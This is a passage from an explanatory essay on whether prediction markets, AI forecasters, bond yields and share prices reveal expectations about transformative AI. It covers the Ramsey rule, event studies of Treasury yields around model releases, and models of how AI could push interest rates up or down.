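Prices could get worse if many traders use similar AI models and don't realise that the models make the same mistakes. In ForecastGym, the average of the four models was no more accurate than the best one. The models' Brier scores imply, by an identity that Da and Huang used, that the models were typically about 8 points from their own average, while that average was about 18 points from the market price. So when the models disagreed with the market, they mostly disagreed in the same direction. Before Norway's central bank raised rates, all four models lowered their estimates of the chance of a rise as their notes focused on falling inflation, while the market price went up.

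A trader who treats four such forecasts as independent confirmation will bet too much, and many traders doing this would push the price towards the shared error. Anyone with a different source of information could then profit, so the error should not last in a busy market, though it might in a thin one. ForecastGym probably overstates the similarity between forecasts, because all the models read the same search results. But companies' systems often rely on the same few underlying models, and more bots don't necessarily help. In the summer FutureEval tournament, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the top ten.

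### From two weeks to AGI

All the ForecastGym questions closed within two weeks, and the Bridgewater system's markets had all resolved by the time of the test. AGI questions have no outcomes yet, so *w* can't be estimated for them. The market price is also a weaker baseline for these questions, because a ten-year contract can be far from the true probability without giving anyone a profitable trade. A good forecast might therefore deserve much more weight relative to a ten-year price than to a two-week price, but this is a guess from the theory.

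The short-term results also depended heavily on search. Without it, none of ForecastGym's models did better than always answering 50%. An AI can look up this morning's sales figures, but there is no comparable page about the date of AGI, so that forecast has to rely on judgement about trends, which these tests measure much less.

AI systems also seem to share human forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both done this every year, although the same methods work well on other subjects. Mixing an AI forecast with a human consensus won't correct an error that both make.

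Many AGI forecasts are conditional too. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, assume no major slowdown. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander they expected gradual improvement, and that AI probably still trailed top superforecasters on such questions.

AI questions with deadlines within a year or so would make a more relevant test. If the price's Brier score is around 0.15 and the typical gap between forecast and price is 21 points, it would take about 330 unrelated questions to estimate *w* with a standard error of 0.1. The real-money exchanges have probably settled too few. Manifold has resolved more than 4,000 AI markets, which is enough, but it uses play money and many of those markets depend on the same model releases. Researchers would have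 to record the AI's forecasts and the prices on the same day, before anyone knows the answers.

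## Whether interest rates contain expectations of transformative AI

Most AI contracts on the exchanges settle within a year or two and attract little money. The US Treasury, by contrast, sells bonds that run for 30 years, and private investors held about $17 trillion of its debt in early 2023. In a forum post that January, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term bond prices amount to a forecast about transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly accelerates economic growth or puts human survival at risk.

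Their argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save for then, and people who expect humanity to be extinct by then have none. Both groups would save less and borrow more, which would raise real rates. But long-term real rates were low in 2022, when the US 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% and ended the year at 1.6%. So either investors don't expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years, or the bond market is badly wrong and investors with more accurate expectations can profit from the error.

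The argument doesn't depend on whether AI turns out well. Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth could raise profits.

### The Ramsey rule

Suppose someone gives up a dollar of spending today and buys a bond with a real interest rate of *r*. After *T* years the dollar has grown to e^(*rT*) dollars. Each of those dollars matters less than a dollar does today, for two reasons. People are impatient, which reduces the value of future money at a rate *ρ* per year. They will also be richer. If spending grows at a rate *g*, the value of an extra dollar falls at a rate *γg*, where *γ* measures how quickly money loses its appeal as people get richer. With *γ* = 1, someone who is twice as rich cares half as much about an extra dollar. Buying the bond and spending the dollar are equally attractive when the interest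 makes up for both effects:

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

Under the Ramsey rule with *ρ* = 1% and *γ* = 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the figure Chow and his co-authors use for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

The risk of extinction works like extra impatience. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity ends within a year, and incomes otherwise stay the same. Someone who borrows $10 at 100% interest repays $20 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected repayment is $10. At any lower rate, anyone who believes in this risk would want to borrow.

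### Do real rates follow expected growth?

The academic version of the post, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), tests the rule on countries' past interest rates. Most earlier researchers estimated real rates by taking ordinary bond yields and subtracting a forecast of inflation based on past inflation. Such forecasts can be far off. In September 2023, for example, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The paper mainly uses inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates directly.

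They compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth over the same period. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real rates were 0.60 to 0.65 points higher, and expected growth explained 21% to 27% of the variation in rates. In a larger sample that used ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, the figures were only 0.19 points and 1%. They put more trust in comparisons of changes over time. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by a point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, though changes in expected growth explained no more than 10% of the variation in rate changes.

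If that average holds, growth of 5% instead of 2% would raise real rates by about 1.6 points, and growth of 30% would raise them by about 15. The second figure is a very long extrapolation, but even a third of that rise would be obvious.

The correlation doesn't show that household saving decisions cause it. When companies find many good investments, they borrow more, which raises interest rates now, and the investments produce growth later. Rates would then rise before periods of fast growth even if no household changed its saving. The 2023 paper planned to test causation with announcements of new patents, but that part was unfinished. By December 2024 the researchers claimed that higher growth expectations do cause higher real rates, according to the abstract in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025).

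Some earlier studies found little or no relationship between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. Andrews and Farboodi, who describe the 2026 version of the paper, note that those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The term matters because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy for a year or two, so high short-term rates can come before low growth even if high expected growth raises long-term rates.

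Evidence about extinction is much thinner, since nobody has a record of how the risk has changed. The best evidence comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but we can't infer from either how much interest rates would rise if everybody faced the same risk at once.

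### How much a given probability adds

In their post, Chow and his co-authors calculated what interest rates should be if investors believed some well-known forecasts. They used the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates, which give transformative AI a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. Their model put the 30-year real rate at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI. Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% only moved the rate from 5.8% to 6.3%, so bond yields couldn't show whether investors feared AI or welcomed it.

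We can get nearly the same results from a simple formula. Suppose there is a probability *q* that money will be worthless by the time a bond matures in *T* years, either because nobody is left to spend it or because everybody already has all they want. The bond then has value only in the remaining cases, so its price falls to a fraction 1 − *q* of what it would otherwise be. Its yearly yield rises by

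−ln(1 − *q*)/*T*.

| Chance that money is worthless when the bond matures | Added to a 5-year yield | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 4.5 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 13.9 points | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Cotra's yearly probabilities add up to a 63% chance over 30 years, for which the formula adds 3.3 percentage points to the interest rate. The model gave a slightly lower figure, 3.1, because money doesn't become completely worthless if fast growth starts only shortly before the bond matures.

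A 10% chance of transformative AI within five years should be easy to see in a five-year bond's yield, but a 10% chance within 30 years adds only about a third of a percentage point to a 30-year bond's yield. In the post's model, a 10% chance by 2043 added half a point and a 20% chance added 1.1 points. A 50% chance within five years, continuing at the same yearly rate afterwards, added 13 points. The post's claim that markets were rejecting the shortest timelines was therefore well supported, but the evidence was much weaker for anything beyond about ten years.

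A bond's yield reflects only what investors expect to happen before it matures. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with the arrival of AGI within 20 years. But an investor who thought AGI was certain to arrive in 15 years, and impossible before then, would see no reason for one-year rates to be high. The 30-year rate of 1.6% that the paper also cites is better evidence.

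Interest rates respond to the expected economic effects of AGI, not to its arrival date itself. In mid-2026 the Metaculus forecast implied a 42% chance of its general AI system before 2030. If money became worthless as soon as that system arrived, a bond maturing at the start of 2030 would have yielded about 16 percentage points more than normal. If an arrival before 2030 had only a 1 in 20 chance of making money worthless by then, the increase would be 0.6 points. Bond investors could therefore accept both the Metaculus forecast and low interest rates if they expected the economy to change slowly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. So the bond market gives some evidence about AI's economic effects, but very little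 about when Metaculus's general AI system will arrive.

### Other influences on long-term rates

On 31 March 2026, Halperin said the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he still considered this within historical norms and far below what rates would be if markets shared the beliefs about AI common in San Francisco. He thought rates ruled out economic growth of 10% or 30% any time soon. He said growth of 5% would be "astounding" but hard to detect from interest rates.

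The 30-year rate has risen 1.15 points since the end of 2022. In the post's model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise it by about the same amount. If low rates in 2023 were evidence against transformative AI, the increase since then should be evidence for it, though weak evidence, because rates can rise for many other reasons.

The 30-year interest rate is weak evidence about transformative AI because the probability it implies depends on what the rate would be if nobody expected transformative AI, and economists don't know that normal rate to within a point. If the normal rate is 2%, the extra 0.75 points in the current rate imply a 20% chance that money will be worthless within 30 years. If it is 1%, the implied chance is 41%, and if it is 3%, there is nothing left for AI to explain. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch,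 2026) reviews estimates of the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many of these estimates have risen by about one point since 2020, after falling by about two points between 2007 and 2020 in a survey of professional forecasters. Economists attribute much of the long decline to slower productivity growth, ageing populations and higher saving in emerging economies.

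Christensen and Rudebusch looked for the cause of the recent increase in the natural rate by adding up how much it moved around news about government deficits, AI and monetary policy. Deficit news explained about a fifth of the increase, and news about AI and monetary policy explained none. Rates fell around AI model releases, as Andrews and Farboodi also found. Christensen and Rudebusch call the increase a puzzle. A lasting one-point rise adds as much to a 30-year yield as a 26% chance that money becomes worthless, so a movement that economists can't explain is as large as the signal we would be looking for.

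Some other influences on interest rates are much bigger than expectations of transformative AI. In autumn 2021 the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%, which guaranteed that buyers would lose more than two thirds of their purchasing power over the life of the bond. Adding a 50% chance of transformative AI within those 50 years would have raised the yield by only 1.4 percentage points, to −1.0%.

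AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting a transformation, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Halperin thought this borrowing was probably already pushing rates up, and mentioned a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued. A Reuters columnist gave a similar explanation for rising bond yields in 2026, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment would total $7.6 trillion over five years. An oil shock had also pushed yields up.

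Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate in 2025 because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, expects AI to reduce costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep real rates lower without overheating the economy. If the Fed acts on Warsh's view, optimism about AI could lower short-term rates for several years, and those rates should be the most sensitive to an early arrival of transformative AI.

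Andrews and Farboodi suggest comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones to rule out some explanations for changes in yields. If money might become worthless, all assets that pay on the same date should lose the same proportion of their value, so the yields on an ordinary and an inflation-linked bond that mature together should rise equally. If the gap between their yields changes, something else must be moving it, such as expected inflation. But an unchanged gap wouldn't confirm the AI explanation, since heavier borrowing could also raise both yields equally.

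### Would investors who expect transformative AI bet on it?

Chow and his co-authors think that a mistake this large would not last, because investors could profit so much from trading against it. A bond's duration measures how sensitive its price is to interest rates. Privately held Treasury debt had an average duration of about four years, so a three-point rise in rates would cut its value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Investors could make far more per dollar by shorting long-term bonds, which means selling borrowed bonds in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The post estimates that a fund with a duration of 20 years would fall by 60%. That is a straight-line approximation, and a single payment due in 20 years would lose closer to 45% of its value, but the profit would still be very large.

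However, a correct bet on transformative AI may tie up an investor's money until money no longer matters. A contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would be worth nothing to whoever holds it that day, because they would be either dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference. The owner the day before knows this and can't expect to find a buyer. The same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, so the contract should be worth nothing today, even if everybody knows that the AI is coming.

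A bet against bonds is better than this contract because it can pay off before the AI arrives. If other investors change their minds early enough, the person making the bet can spend the profit while money is still useful. In effect, the bet is on what other investors will believe. If transformative AI is six years away and most investors will notice only in the last few months, an investor who bets on it today gains almost nothing. Chow and his co-authors reply that this problem requires both a very sudden takeoff and a lot of scepticism about how well markets work. The first condition seems too strict, since a gradual takeoff would cause the same problem if investors were slow to recognise it.

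They also point out that it makes sense for people who expect transformative AI to borrow and spend now, including on charity, even if the market never agrees and rates never rise. But it takes a great many people to move interest rates this way. The world saves roughly a quarter of its output, or more than $25 trillion a year. If 1,000 billionaires each spent an extra $100 million a year, they would reduce that saving by less than half a percent. The wealthiest and best-informed investors can move the price of one company's shares by trading on what they know, but they can't spend enough to change the real interest rate.

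So the argument works only if many ordinary savers expect transformative AI, or if investors expect other people to start expecting it soon. Commenters under the post disagreed about whether traders had considered the question. One thought that traders hadn't formed any probability for transformative AI, in which case the price couldn't reveal one. Another replied that traders had a huge incentive to look for important probabilities they were ignoring. A third said that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. Prices of long-term contracts on prediction markets can stay wrong for the same reason.

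The commenters also argued about whether markets had been slow to react to Covid-19. US shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, two weeks after some members of the forum had started stocking up on supplies. But 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for better evidence. Either way, investors who were late still had time to react, which they might not have with transformative AI.

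### When money stays useful

The previous formula applies only if money becomes worthless. More generally, let *m* be the ratio of an extra dollar's value after the transformation to what its value would have been otherwise. The yield then changes by −ln(1 − *q* + *qm*)/*T*. The table shows the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI on a 30-year bond.

| What happens after AI arrives | Value of an extra dollar (*m*) | Change in the 30-year yield |
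|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or everybody has all they want | 0 | +0.74 points |
| 30% growth for the last ten years before the bond matures | 0.09 | +0.67 points |
| 30% growth for the last two years | 0.62 | +0.27 points |
| New products keep money as useful as before | 1 | 0 |
| Bondholders lose their jobs and need money three times as much | 3 | −1.12 points |

The two rows with 30% growth assume that *γ* = 1 and that growth would otherwise be 2%.

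Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that some economic growth gives people more of what they already buy, while some gives them things that didn't exist before. A person with ten times as many clothes may not want more, but if AI invents a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, a retired person might badly want the money for it. Chow and his co-authors accept that new goods could keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever, in which case growth from AI would not raise real rates. The same is true if people care only about how much they spend compared with others. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates in both cases, so the objection weakens the bond market's evidence against beneficial AI much more than its evidence against catastrophe.

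Uncertainty is another reason for rates to stay low. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more in case it makes them poor, since that is when they would most need the money. If growth is uncertain in a simple, bell-curve way, the Ramsey rule becomes

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²Var(*g*).

When growth varies by two points from year to year, the last term is only 0.02 points at *γ* = 1. But uncertainty about a coming AI boom could be much larger. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates what profits could justify the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms. According to the summary in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, its model raises average growth from 2% to 7% but the risk-free interest rate by only half a point, because people save so much as a precaution. The simple Ramsey rule with *γ* = 1 would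 raise the rate by five points. If the model is right, investors could already expect growth faster than any in modern US history, and it would be hard to see this in bond yields.

Maresca has written two papers that reach opposite conclusions about interest rates. In the first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over all human work, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns when the AI arrives. In the baseline case, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. Households therefore try to accumulate more capital beforehand, but this leaves them all worse off because their relative gains cancel out.

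Lenders want a higher interest rate because, unlike owners of capital, they get no claim on AI labour. Suppose that capital earns 3% a year, that AI has a 2% chance of arriving within the year, and that each dollar of capital would then bring a claim on AI labour worth $4. That claim adds an expected 8 cents per dollar to the return on capital, so a lender would want about 11%. With timelines from Cotra and Metaculus, Maresca's full model gives one-year rates of 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

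Actual rates are far from that level. Under this model, that implies most households do not expect AI to replace them soon or do not expect ownership of capital to decide who benefits. Maresca concedes that the average household probably doesn't share the Metaculus forecasters' beliefs. The model also holds total labour fixed. If companies could build as many AI workers as they liked, households would have less reason to compete for them.

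In the second paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. This time many workers can't invest in risky assets such as shares. They expect to lose their wages, so they save as much as they can in safe assets, which pushes the risk-free rate down. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca saying the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

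The models differ mainly in who can buy capital. In their 2023 post, Chow and his co-authors addressed inequality by arguing that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so the rich people who expect to benefit most from AI would determine interest rates. But their 2023 paper describes a standard model in which people can't borrow freely and the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save. If frightened workers most want to save, they can hold rates down while wealthy investors look forward to abundance. The paper still finds that faster growth raises rates in such models, although the relationship is more complicated when people's individual risks change with the economy. Maresca's second model produces the opposite result because many of its workers expect to lose their wages and can't buy risky assets.

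Andrews and Farboodi list two other mechanisms that could lower yields. The gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save most of their income and want safe assets. Faster growth may also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors accept a lower return on them.

Safe interest rates alone can't show which of Maresca's models is more accurate, because the near-zero rates in the second model would look much like the low rates of the 2010s. The second model also predicts, more distinctively, that the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds will rise from 6% to more than 20% a year as they come to expect AI that can do most jobs.

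## How bond and stock prices respond to AI news

The level of interest rates is hard to interpret because economists don't know what rates would be if nobody expected transformative AI. Changes in rates around AI news avoid much of this problem, since that baseline probably moves very little within a few weeks. If bond yields shift each time a company releases an important model, investors probably think such releases matter for the whole economy.

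### Yields around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi listed the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released their main models. Sixteen of those dates were in 2025. They followed US government bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it.

On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which may be because companies often give outsiders early access. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

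A plain average would count many days several times. In 2025, 16 windows of 61 trading days had to fit into a year of about 250, so a typical day belonged to about four of them. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that splits each day's change in yield among all the releases nearby:

Δ*y*<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>τ</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *α*<sub>j</sub> · 1[*t* = *τ* + *j*] + *ε*<sub>t</sub>.

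Δ*y*<sub>t</sub> is the change in yield on day *t*, *τ* runs over the release dates, and *α*<sub>j</sub> is the typical change *j* days after a release (or before it, if *j* is negative). The bracket equals 1 when day *t* is *j* days from release *τ* and 0 otherwise, and *ε*<sub>t</sub> is everything else. If a Tuesday comes five days after one release and ten days before another, the formula treats its change as *α*<sub>5</sub> + *α*<sub>−10</sub> + *ε*<sub>t</sub>. The sum of the *α*'s over the window is the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect, which can't be quite true of, for example, GPT-4 and Grok 1.5.

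Thirty releases are not many, and plenty of other news moved bonds in these years, so the falls could have been luck. Andrews and Farboodi checked this in two main ways:

- **Permutation test:** They drew fake release dates at random, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, and reran the regression. After 5,000 draws, they counted how often the fake dates gave a change as extreme as the real ones. This works if the timing of releases within a year is as good as random.
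- **Time-shift test:** They kept the real dates and slid the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This allows for companies that time their releases in response to one another, but it assumes that yields behave in the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 and is less likely to detect a real effect.

They then split the releases by whether the median date for the general AI system on Metaculus moved earlier or later between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after it. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The p-values in the table give the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, and are corrected for examining many bonds at once.

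| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the Metaculus date moved earlier | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 where the Metaculus date moved earlier | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the Metaculus date moved later | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 where the Metaculus date moved later | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

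The evidence is moderate for all the releases together and much stronger for the 17 that came with faster expected progress. It is also stronger in the narrower window than in the wider one, which was the baseline. Andrews and Farboodi defend the narrower window because most of the movement happens inside it, but they could see this only after looking at the data.

Several checks make other explanations less likely. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4 and Claude came out, and a banking panic lowers bond yields regardless of AI news. But leaving out any single date hardly changed the results for the 17 releases. Leaving out two or three could make the results statistically insignificant, though yields still fell. The falls at long maturities remained significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. They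 also remained significant when the fake dates used for comparison came only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or bond auctions.

### What the split shows about Metaculus

Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the 30 releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. For 20-year Treasury bonds it was 0.59 in the narrower window, so the more a release moved the Metaculus date earlier, the more yields tended to fall. The corrected p-value across all the bonds was 0.003. In the wider window, the 20-year correlation was 0.17 and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

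This is useful evidence about a forecast that nobody can score yet. Revisions to the Metaculus median seem to contain information about something bond investors also care about, because random revisions should be unrelated to prices in one of the world's most heavily traded markets.

However, the p-value of 0.003 is probably too small, because the ranking test treats the 30 releases as separate pieces of evidence even though some of their windows overlap. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so in the narrower window the two releases share 28 of their 30 daily changes, in both yields and Metaculus dates. The windows for three releases between 12 and 18 November also overlap.

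The design also can't show whether Metaculus or the bond market moved first, because it measures both over the same weeks. Forecasters and investors may have reacted to the same model, some investors may have watched Metaculus, or some forecasters may have followed the markets. Andrews and Farboodi expected Metaculus to be slower, since its members don't stake money. Investors also couldn't have traded on the split, because it depends on the Metaculus median 15 trading days after the release, when yields had already fallen.

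For the same reason, the result doesn't show that Metaculus adds information for someone who already watches bond yields, or vice versa. A better test would check whether the Metaculus revision in the first half of each window predicts the change in yields in the second half, and whether the early change in yields predicts the later Metaculus revision. It would need more releases, spaced further apart.

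Yields fell after good news about AI progress but, oddly, didn't rise after bad news. One possible reason is that the 13 "bad" releases weren't bad news. Metaculus's probability of human-machine parity by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. A model can disappoint people who expected AGI in 2030 and still make AGI by 2040 look more likely. But the parity forecast has been near its ceiling since 2023, so these averages come almost entirely from the early releases.

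### Why good AI news might lower yields

The theory that links growth and extinction risk to interest rates predicts that news of faster AI progress will raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, if this theory is right, the average AI release lowered investors' expectations of growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, their estimate of the yearly chance that money stops mattering by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts.

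Over 30 releases, these effects add up to a 1.47-point drop in growth or a 2.93-point drop in the yearly chance. The second figure seems impossible to take literally. A chance can't fall below zero, so unless news between releases kept pushing it back up, it must have been at least 2.93% a year before ChatGPT. A chance that high would by itself have added about three points to long-term real rates, but the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

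A lower chance that money becomes worthless probably doesn't fully explain the changes in bond prices. It would have affected ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, but ordinary bonds gained more at maturities of about nine years and longer, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation in the long run.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other mechanisms, several of which economists proposed after reading an earlier draft:

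- **A savings glut.** In Caballero's model, extra saving by the wealthy households that gain most from AI lowers interest rates, which in turn helps to keep AI shares expensive.
- **Safer government debt.** Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that yields fall because faster growth makes US government debt safer. Wachter and Wachter give an idea of the size. With growth two points higher for 30 years and the same deficits before interest, US debt would end up at roughly 65% of GDP instead of 120%. They think this could take 0.2 to 0.4 points off yields.
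- **Hedging.** Chen treats rapid AI progress as a possible disaster for ordinary investors. If AI might take away their income, they will pay more for assets that still pay out when that happens, including safe bonds.
- **Unequal gains.** In Maresca's second model, workers who fear for their wages buy safe bonds even though the whole economy is growing faster.

We can compare some of these by asking what would lower a ten-year yield by 0.1 percentage points. In the table, we assume *γ* = 2 in the Ramsey rule, which means an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to people whose spending halves.

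| Explanation | Change in beliefs that lowers a ten-year yield by 0.1 points | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Expected growth falls by 0.05 points a year | Hard to square with faster AI progress |
| Money is less likely to become worthless | The chance within ten years falls by about 1 point | Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds should gain equally, but they didn't |
| Hedging | The chance that AI halves people's spending rises from 0 to 0.33% | Chen's account suggests share prices might rise too, but they showed no clear change |
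| Safer government debt | Investors ask for 0.1 points less as compensation for default risk | The cost of insuring against a US default barely moved |

The hedging explanation requires the smallest change in beliefs, because even a small chance of a very bad outcome has a large effect on the value of safe assets. This makes it and Maresca's closely related explanation attractive, but it doesn't show that either is right. The explanation based on US default risk looks weaker, because corporate bond yields also fell and the extra yield that companies pay over the government did not widen around the 17 faster releases. But Andrews and Farboodi looked only at five-year default insurance, and worries about US debt mostly concern later decades.

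When AI news is good, extra borrowing by companies should push yields up. If so, whatever lowered yields had a larger effect than the observed fall.

### Open and closed models

The 30 releases were all closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) private. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also covered open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, using a sample of 23 open and 24 closed releases.

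Fifteen trading days after the release of a closed model, 30-year Treasury yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below their trend. After the release of an open model, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points above it. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but in several robustness tests the rise after open releases was not. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero.

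A pooled effect of zero is easier to reconcile with an efficient market than a reliable fall in yields around releases. If yields reliably fell, investors could profit by buying bonds whenever a release seemed near, since a fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 20-year bond with a single final payment by about 2%. Release dates are partly predictable. Björkegren notes that the Polymarket price for the week of GPT-5's release began to rise four days beforehand. Repeated falls would mean that investors kept making the same mistake, much like the forecasters whose revisions kept going in the same direction.

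Andrews and Farboodi first circulated their findings on 14 July 2025, and seven of the 30 release dates they studied came after that. If investors had learned about the pattern and traded on it, the effect should have started to shrink or to appear earlier, but seven dates are too few to show whether it did.

Björkegren also found no consistent difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. This doesn't necessarily contradict Andrews and Farboodi. If faster progress in closed models lowers yields and faster progress in open models raises them, the two effects would cancel out in a mixed sample. Björkegren's estimates point in that direction but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which publish their models' weights, the pattern was similar but less statistically significant. The evidence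 for a link between Metaculus and bond yields therefore comes mainly from closed models.

Björkegren split the releases by quality, by distance from the best model, and by whether the developer was Chinese. None of these splits explained the difference, even though open models tend to be less advanced and many come from China. With the Metaculus and open–closed comparisons, that makes five splits. The chance that at least one of five unrelated splits reaches p < 0.01 by luck is about 5%, so the result is unlikely to come from trying many comparisons, but it is possible.

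Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more companies to invest in AI, which would raise demand for borrowing. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains more widely. This would fit the savings-glut and hedging explanations, in which yields fall because the gains go to a few people. Bond yields would then depend at least as much on who investors think will benefit from AI as on how soon they expect AGI.

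### Why share prices are hard to read

People who invest in AI companies seem to have more at stake in AI news than people who own bonds. But their share prices are worse evidence about AI timelines. A common formula for the price of a share is

*P* = *D*/(*r* − *g*),

where *D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the expected growth of dividends. AI news can change both *g* and *r*. Under the Ramsey rule with *γ* = 1, an extra point of economic growth raises interest rates by one point. If dividends also grow by an extra point, *r* − *g* stays the same and so does the share price. Investors could expect an enormous boom without any rise in the stock market. With *γ* = 2, shares would fall.

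Some AI progress also lowers the price of stocks that many people would buy to bet on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later the AI chipmaker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. Björkegren cites this as a case in which investors needed time to understand a release. News reports linked the fall to doubts about how much companies needed to spend on AI.

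Andrews and Farboodi ran their regression on the S&P 500 index of large US companies and on Nvidia. Both mostly moved as they would have around random dates, whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later. The few significant differences came early in the window, weeks before the release. Björkegren found signs that technology shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too noisy to rely on.

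Releases may still have affected expectations despite these weak results. In May 2026, dividends were about 1.06% of the S&P 500's price, so *r* − *g* was also about 1.06%. If lower interest rates had reduced *r* by 0.1 points at every horizon and nothing else had changed, the price formula suggests that the index would have risen by about 10%. A rise that large would be hard to miss across 30 releases, so either something else offset it, such as lower expected dividends or more fear of risk, or long-run required returns fell by much less than bond yields did. The 10% is a rough guide at best, because the formula is extremely sensitive when *r* and *g* are this close.

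Wachter and Wachter use the same formula to estimate long-run growth from share prices. They add a 5% premium for the risk of shares to the 2.7% real yield on 30-year bonds, which gives a required return of about 8%. Subtracting the 1.06% dividend yield leaves dividend growth of about 7% a year after inflation. But nobody can observe the premium directly, and a premium of 3% would give growth of about 4.6%. Counting share buybacks, which also return money to shareholders, would lower the estimate further. The 7% figure therefore depends as much on the assumed premium as on what investors have revealed about AI.

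### What capital spending implies

Companies' investment also reflects their expectations. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on equipment and buildings in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They forecast a total of about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. That would be 3.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

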